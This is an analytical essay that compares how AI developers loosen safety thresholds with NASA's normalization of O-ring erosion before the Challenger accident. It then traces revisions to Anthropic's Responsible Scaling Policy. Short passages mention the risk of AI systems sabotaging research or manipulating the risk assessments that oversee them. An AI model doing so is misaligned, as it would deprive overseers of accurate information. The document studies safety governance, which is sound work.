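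Personal responsibility fits the case of AI developers better. At Anthropic, the two officers who judge each Risk Report also propose amendments to the policy. Developers tend to release models in series, each somewhat more capable than the last. If Larch's managers approved one model in March and a slightly stronger one arrives in June, finding the June model too dangerous raises the awkward question of whether they should have approved the March model. They can avoid that question by interpreting the new evidence the same way they interpreted the old.

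But the managers are responsible for the limit as well as for the releases. Someone who wrote a threshold, defended it in public and perhaps joined the company because of it would have to admit a mistake to loosen it, so self-justification could make the limit harder to move. The theory doesn't predict which commitment will win, and citing it only when a limit moves would be selective. Managers may often keep both commitments by leaving the wording of the limit unchanged and finding that the model falls just below it.

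Having to justify decisions publicly can also make people either more or less likely to persist. In the partner experiments, people persisted more when they thought someone was watching. But Simonson and Staw found less escalation among people who would be judged on how they made their decisions. Publishing a safety report might therefore help if readers examine how the developer reached its conclusion, but do harm if the company mainly feels it has to show that its earlier assurances were correct.

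The potential losses from stopping are probably the strongest pressure, and they can influence even a manager with no psychological bias. Staw's students lost nothing by giving up on a division. A developer that holds back a model may lose revenue, customers and staff to rivals that don't, and it may believe that those rivals are less careful. These losses lie in the future, so a rational manager would consider them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described pressure on such assessments. Loosening a limit for this reason is not escalation of commitment in Staw's sense, although the outcome can be the same. It also calls for a remedy other than replacing the manager, because a new manager would face the same potential losses.

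Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because all of them predict that a limit will loosen when a valuable model is about to cross it. The best test would be inside a company. Larch could give the same test results to two groups of employees with similar expertise and shareholdings, only one of which had approved the previous model. If the approvers consistently estimated the risk as lower, responsibility for having approved the earlier model would be distorting their judgement. If the two groups agreed but outside experts with no shares estimated the risk as higher, money or company culture would be the likelier cause. If all three groups agreed, there would be little sign of bias in the estimates.

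Staff changes offer a cruder test. If responsibility for past decisions matters, a new officer should be more willing than their predecessor to find that a model has crossed a threshold, or to say that an earlier assessment wrongly ruled this out. A single case would prove little, since companies often change officers and strategy at the same time.

If the burden of stopping leads developers to revise their limits, outsiders should see developers keep the commitments that are easy to honour and rewrite the harder ones. The record described so far loosely fits this prediction. Several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, while Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause, which would have been far harder to keep. But Anthropic may also have learned that the original promise was badly designed, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

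If a developer delayed an important model for months because of a limit it had set years earlier, while the same managers were in charge and rivals released similar models, that would be strong evidence against all of these accounts. The evidence would be nearly as strong if a company tightened a threshold and its own next model was restricted as a result. A list of loosened limits would not be enough to support the escalation account. That would take evidence that the people who made the earlier decisions judged the new evidence more leniently than others with the same information and the same stake in the result.

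## How do organisations come to accept warning signs as normal?

Limits can also loosen when nobody is defending an earlier decision, because people who deal with a problem every day can stop seeing it as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after four years of damage to booster rocket seals. One of the seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

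### Damage to the O-rings

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick. The secondary ring was a backup in case hot gas got past the primary one, and putty shielded them both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no erosion of the rings.

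In a 1977 test, before the first shuttle flight, the metal parts of a booster joint bent apart under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would matter much, and NASA flew with the same basic joint, using larger rings and thicker shims.

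The table shows the four flights that most changed what NASA accepted. Field joints connect the segments of a booster, and the nozzle joint is at its lower end.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Acceptable, with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
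| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas past primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | 0.171 inches on a primary ring in a nozzle joint, 0.032 on the secondary | A formal launch constraint, then six waivers in a row |

In 1984 NASA replaced its standard of no erosion with one that allowed up to 0.090 inches, because erosion had already happened. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of hot gas could burn away at most that much of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held the pressure. NASA approved the next flight based on that margin of less than 6 per cent.

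One of NASA's safety checks then made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages to 200 pounds per square inch. The air now blew holes in the putty, which focused hot gas on the rings. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure to be sure of the seal. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 88 per cent. For both kinds of joint together, the Commission's records show erosion, escaping gas or heating on 2 of the first 9 flights (the boosters from one of the 9 sank) and on 12 of the next 15.

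The April 1985 flight should have ended confidence in the 0.090 figure, since the damage was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this one never had. He may have been right, but as the astronaut Sally Ride suggested to him at the Commission's hearings, an analysis that had failed for the nozzle joint was also suspect for the field joints. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before another launch, and then waived it flight by flight. In December, while a team was still looking for a repair, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he said he had been asked to do it.

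The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol had found that cold rubber was slow to spring back. At 100°F a compressed ring stayed in contact with the moving metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. Mulloy objected that this would create a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 flights under the existing rules. According to testimony that the Presidential Commission gathered, the engineers usually had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that night they were trying to prove that it wasn't. They could not, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F.

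The managers looked only at flights with damage, whose temperatures showed no clear pattern. Data from the undamaged flights was also available, and including it would have shown them that field joints had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above.

### Treating damage as a safety margin

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was particularly critical of officials for treating partial damage as evidence of safety. On the flight of January 1985, gas had burned through about a third of a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared it to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times the expected load, in case of hidden flaws or unusual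 traffic. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design didn't allow for cracks. Nobody understood why the erosion varied so much, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep the next time. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points showed twice as much erosion as the curve predicted.

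Feynman found a similar loosening of the rules for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, NASA would approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing, and the aviation regulator treated any crack as a failure. Blades then cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, which removed the factor of two. Officials later argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke, and Feynman remarked, "With this definition no engine has yet failed." In Larch's terms, NASA had shrunk the safety margin and then redefined the threshold.

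Managers and engineers also disagreed about the overall risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk from the main engines alone, which those at the manufacturer estimated at 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall at 1 in 300.

Later flights allow a rough check. By February 2003 NASA had flown 113 missions and lost two shuttles. If each flight had the same independent chance p of disaster, the probability of at least two losses would be

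1 − (1 − p)¹¹³ − 113p(1 − p)¹¹².

This is about 31 per cent if p is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and less than one in a million if p is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, so only the engineers' figure was plausible.

The 24 safe flights the managers could point to were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a 12 per cent chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

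### Why nobody stopped the launches

Vaughan thinks NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, recounts how she noticed members of the Commission treating NASA's waivers as reckless exceptions, when at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure. She came to believe that people had mostly followed the rules, and that following them had made everyone feel safe.

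Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later study of NASA's two shuttle accidents, gives a three-part explanation. One part is the culture of the groups that worked on the problem. The shuttle was experimental and came back with something wrong after every mission, so an anomaly was not alarming in itself. After a flight with a damaged ring, the next flight often had little or no damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Engineers thought some bad results were too unusual to happen again, and they saw others so often that they took them as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

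Production pressure also contributes. NASA depended on Congress for its yearly budget and had promised frequent flights. It stopped launches for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but would not delay them to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Vaughan calls the remaining element structural secrecy. The way the organisation passed on information kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody was hiding it. Senior reviewers had to rely on analysis from the teams they were reviewing, and that analysis became shorter at each level. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing that discussed temperature was reduced to a single chart with no mention of temperature by the time it reached the top. NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation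 they were checking, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the claim that people followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Presidential Commission found that managers at that level did not know about this one. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to please a major customer. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the early decisions to accept erosion than for the last six months before the launch, when several engineers were openly alarmed. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in July 1985 that a failed field joint could cost lives.

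### The second accident and a more general model

In 2003 foam from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its wing 82 seconds after launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The design had allowed for no such debris, but foam had come off repeatedly, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, managers told them to show a "mandatory need", which was very difficult without the photographs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the decisions about foam and O-rings as following identical paths.

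That conclusion supports Vaughan less than it seems to, because she largely wrote the chapter it comes from, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The events still count as evidence. If anything, the foam is the clearer case of normalization, since the investigators found no series of memos raising concerns like the one Thiokol's engineers had left.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in 1997. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures push the organisation towards the accident boundary without anyone deciding to go there. Safety campaigns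 push back, but people feel the pressures of money and workload every day, whereas they may discover the accident boundary only by crossing it. Extra layers of protection can make that boundary harder to see, as NASA's secondary rings did for several years, because wearing one layer away has no immediate effect.

Rasmussen's model gives a reason why small changes mostly go in one direction, which is only an assumption in the arithmetic of compounding. But the model is qualitative, so a manager can't use it to measure how far away the boundary is, and people can make almost any accident fit it afterwards.

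### Could anyone have told beforehand?

Hindsight is the main difficulty with all these accounts. Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison works only in retrospect, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. The word "deviance" is open to a similar objection. Both investigations began with a disaster and traced the history of one of the many problems that NASA had accepted. A fair test would also count the accepted problems that never hurt anyone.

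Engineers often learn from use that a part can tolerate more than its designers expected, and changing the limit is then the right decision. The shuttle engine's turbine blades may be an example. Feynman conceded that officials might be right that a cracked blade would last through a mission, and redesigned blades had so far not cracked at all. If Challenger had landed safely and Thiokol had finished its new joint, accepting O-ring erosion might now look like ordinary engineering too.

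Still, one warning sign was visible before the accident. Thiokol had predicted that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and in April 1985 it did. Reviewers could have grounded the shuttle until somebody had tested the new explanation, even without knowing what would happen to Challenger. Instead, NASA raised the leak-check pressure in the nozzle joints and kept flying. Revising a limit looks much more like learning if the people who revise it say in advance what would prove them wrong, and stop if it happens.

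### Do AI developers have an equivalent of the O-rings?

Vaughan's idea applies only when people depart from a standard. NASA had an unusually clear standard, while AI developers are still working out theirs. Suppose three of Larch's models in a row produce gaps of 4, 6 and 9 points in its trial with novices, and nobody carries out an attack. Larch's staff may grow used to these results, but they haven't normalized any deviance, because every result was below the ten-point threshold. If the fourth model produces a gap of 11 points and Larch then moves the threshold to 12, the case starts to resemble NASA's. Even so, Larch might have good evidence that the ten-point threshold was too strict.

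The measurements also differ. Everyone at NASA and Thiokol could agree that a ring had lost 0.053 inches, even if they argued about what that meant, whereas AI developers and their critics often disagree about whether a test measures the dangerous ability at all. Erosion was also a malfunction, while a model that comes close to a capability threshold is usually doing what its developer hoped. The best equivalent of a burnt ring is probably a failed safeguard, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, because a filter has a specific purpose and outsiders can check whether it works.

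Developers also learn less from success than NASA could have. NASA recovered most of its boosters and could see how close each joint had come to failing. If a model causes no catastrophe, its developer may have had good safeguards, or nobody competent may have tried to misuse it. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so a good record with earlier models is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

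Structural secrecy applies better to AI developers. Their senior people rely on in-house specialists to judge the risk, much as NASA's reviewers did. Outsiders can read the developers' published frameworks, unlike NASA's internal reviews, but this helps less if developers announce loosened commitments less often than other changes.

The developers that applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025 handled the burden of proof better than NASA did. Thiokol's engineers were also unsure the night before the launch, but their uncertainty counted against them. A developer that began to demand proof of danger before adding safeguards would repeat NASA's mistake, regardless of what was written in its framework.

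The wording of a framework may not reveal such a change. In December 1982 NASA made its official rating of the O-ring joint stricter, acknowledging that the secondary ring might not work as a backup. (The Columbia investigators give the ratings in the opposite order, but the dated documents in the Presidential Commission's report support the order given here.) NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next launch, and managers went on citing the secondary ring as a reason to fly. Anyone comparing only the two written ratings would have thought NASA was becoming more careful.

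## How have Anthropic's thresholds changed since 2023?

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. Several versions loosened one part of the policy while tightening another, so the changes are easier to follow one threshold at a time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first version had no threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent was for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached this threshold would have required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters against questions about biological weapons and better protection for the model's weights. In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model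 reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3.

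Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same version, because AI that significantly advances AI development could bring changes faster than the company could assess them. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels. According to GovAI, a model would reach the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Once a model passed the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

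The lower level lasted less than a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced both levels with a single threshold. A model would reach it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously used this definition for the higher level, and that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case. Anthropic removed the lower level, the one its models were closest to, two weeks after writing that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that they had reached it.

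Part of the requirement survived in another form, since Anthropic must discuss the danger of sabotage by AI systems in its Risk Reports whether or not a model has reached the research threshold. But the policy no longer has an early threshold for research. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, and the sentence remains in version 3.4. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of the first Risk Report and objected that Anthropic's argument did not address the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

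### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) sets out two ways of reaching the new threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is for overall AI progress to become twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automated research, so that a continued trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

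A footnote explains the doubling with an example. In a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled only if a single year brings that much.

This is a high bar, because AI researchers mainly improve algorithms. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in one year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3³ = 27). If AI only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the year's total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half normal years of combined progress. According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is also different from doubling the speed of progress, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double its output.

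Readers had noticed that version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling. Anthropic replied that it had always meant overall progress, which is the harder of the two to reach. On its website, it described the new definition as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

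Version 3.1 also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, which outsiders can at least try to measure. Version 3.1 compared it with the progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe directly. The new baseline can make the threshold easier or harder to reach. If a surge in computing power meant that developers would have made a 15-fold gain even without AI's help, doubling would require a 225-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. If progress without AI would have slowed down, the requirement would fall.

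Anthropic dealt with the second possibility in July 2026. Under version 3.4, progress must be at least twice the rate expected without AI, and at least twice the fastest rate the company observed over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The threshold also now requires a trend that, if continued, "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas previously this only had to be possible. Anthropic made these changes because people had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, but would have been far slower without AI. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. The threshold was meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

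The three cases below are invented. They assume that past progress was ninefold a year, that version 3.0 refers to overall progress, and that the other conditions hold.

| Effect of AI on research | Yearly gain without AI | Yearly gain with AI | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the speed of algorithmic progress | 9× | 81× | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 9× | 27× | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
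| Makes up for a slowdown | 3× | 9× | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |

The last row is the case that Anthropic excluded in July. The change clearly loosened the policy compared with version 3.1, because every case that meets the new test would also have met the old one. But it mostly undid something that 3.1 had added to 3.0, perhaps by accident.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the main danger is that AI progress accelerates out of control, since progress in the last row is no faster than before. It is less convincing if another danger is that people come to depend on AI for research, because AI accounts for half of the year's progress in that row, by the policy's measure. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate it. A separate threshold for misaligned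 AI systems in high-stakes settings covers part of this danger.

The narrower wording did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and its wording has not changed since version 3.0. The second has changed several times. It was introduced in version 2.1 to cover models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and changed the threshold to cover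 models that could "significantly help threat actors" such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not explain why it removed the two weapon types.

In May 2026, version 3.3 replaced "significantly help" with a more specific test. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main obstacle to making novel weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model reaches the threshold if the team can use it to design, test and release a weapon without such a specialist. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

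Suppose a team already employs one of these specialists, and a model cuts the team's work from four years to one. Under the old wording, this could easily count as significant help. It doesn't meet the new test, because the model hasn't replaced the specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi calls substitution a reasonable scenario to focus on but worries about considering only that one.

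The same revision also made the threshold stricter in one respect. Version 3.0 covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while version 3.3 covers weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that let a team without a specialist make a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would have been below the old threshold but above the new one. Judging whether the threshold became looser overall requires knowing whether the cases it newly excludes are more likely than those it newly covers.

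The new wording also has a fixed reference point, which is what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore can't conclude that a model adds little just because last year's model was nearly as helpful. Under a rule like this, Larch could not have passed its own trial by giving the comparison group last year's AI models.

The rewording changes Anthropic's conduct less than it would have under the older policy. Once a model reaches this threshold, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, along with policy recommendations on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends stronger security, roughly enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights, but does not promise to provide it on its own.

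### Safety margins, test intervals and insiders

Under the original policy, Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic had to test at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months. If the tests provided the intended buffer, a model that barely passed could gain fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still not be dangerous.

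When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four shortfalls:

- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step.
- In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

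Anthropic judged that none of these problems had significantly affected safety. It responded to the incomplete tests by tracking such gaps, and to the other three problems by changing the policy. Version 2.0 extended the interval from three months to six, with Anthropic saying that frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also clarified the rule on replacing tests and dropped the buffer. Anthropic would instead make "informal estimates" of how further training would affect a model's abilities, because the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

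This is a good reason to distrust the number six, but not obviously a reason to have no number. When engineers can't measure a margin well, they often make it larger. The change also resembles NASA's decision to allow O-ring erosion. Anthropic relaxed the rule after falling short of it, though unlike NASA, it published a list of the shortfalls.

In the same version, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance and approved by its board with a requirement to make a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This could be stricter, because passing a list of outdated tests is no longer enough. But it also gives the company's staff more freedom to decide what counts as a good argument.

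In March 2025, Anthropic removed another precaution from the policy, its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It decided that this was too complicated because dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed only which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the threat from biological weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people having access to an unfiltered model, and that someone is more likely to find a general way around the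 filters than to steal the weights. It also argued that few employees could steal them.

The number of capable employees matters less than Anthropic suggests, because any one of them could publish the weights. A company can also fix a filter after discovering a weakness, but it can't recall published weights. Still, insider theft may be much less likely than someone tricking the filters, and protecting against one's own senior engineers is expensive. Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before having to meet it, as it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use later that month.

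### The escape clause and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic always allowed itself an exception to its safeguards if other developers behaved badly enough. In version 1.0, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe, and more AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival that reached one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would also work to persuade the United States government to regulate. The changelog for version 2.0 does not list the wider exception among its eleven "most notable changes".

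Despite the exception, Anthropic continued to describe the policy as a firm promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a pledge not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this language. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. GovAI notes that others think the original commitment was stronger than that phrase suggests.

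Anthropic mainly justifies the change by arguing that safety depends on what all developers do. If one company stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers determine how fast AI develops. The careful company loses influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world may be more dangerous than if it had kept going. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

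Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that the evidence was seldom clear enough. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that the models were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company probably couldn't implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

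Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to comply with, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it divided the policy into plans it will follow whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry. Another argument for the change, reported by GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause.

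Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. In that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It has separately promised "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but this may not involve a delay.

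Suppose two other companies are about to finish highly capable models, and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. The same is true if Anthropic can't tell how careful they are, and it expects to lack enough information in many cases. Anthropic used to need a reason to lower its safeguards, but the new policy doesn't oblige it to raise them or wait until it has evidence about its competitors.

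These promises also depend on the research threshold, because a "highly capable" model is one that has reached it. A model's ability to replace a world-leading weapons specialist would not by itself trigger either promise to delay. When Anthropic made the research threshold harder to reach in July 2026, it also put off when the promises could apply.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The company correctly says it was always free to pause, but promising to consider a pause does not commit it to pausing.

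GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that it will not have the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but goes ahead anyway. Other developers might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. If the problem is one of collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

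Even so, GovAI came to see the change more favourably. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and it prefers an honest account of the company's limits to a promise the company won't keep. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and later relied on its exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

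The collective-action argument is serious, but it explains some parts of version 3.0 better than others. It can explain why a company would not promise to stop while others continue, or promise to defend its weights against a hostile state at its own expense. It is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic removed the lower research threshold, which mainly required the company to show in writing that it had dealt with the risks from its own models. Anthropic had already begun publishing sabotage reports for its most capable models, so it could evidently do much of that work without waiting for others.

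### Changes that made the policy stricter

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic now also has to publish Risk Reports that cover some models it uses only internally, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with progress reports. The goals are not binding, but the company has met some of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to try not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it makes no similar promise about the capability thresholds.

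In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic had previously chosen after consulting the Trust. It also required regular briefings for the trustees. This gave the Trust real power, but as thezvi points out, it had not requested a review at the time of the August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of that report for METR. Anthropic had the right to block or redact this review and made no redactions. A formal review under the policy would have been more independent, because Anthropic could only have stopped the reviewers from disclosing confidential information.

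Later revisions tightened some reporting rules and loosened others. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a report. But the company now has to share the full text with only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, a change it attributed to its own growth and the sensitivity of some information. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report, but the current version only requires it to seek "comprehensive internal feedback".

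Anthropic has become better at telling readers about small changes. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, including both reworded thresholds. By May 2026 the company had also posted redlines showing the changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not in 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites.

### Revisions and model releases

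The table lists each revision with a major release that followed it, and omits smaller models and updates. The direction given for each revision is a judgement about the revision as a whole.

| Version | Effective date | Direction | Major release that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mixed: no fixed buffer and a longer test interval, but a new research threshold | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
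| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mostly stricter: a new weapons threshold and two research levels | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Looser: security need not stop as many kinds of insider | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Looser on pausing and research, stricter on reporting | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Unclear: the research threshold has a new baseline | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
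| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stricter: more power for the Trust | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
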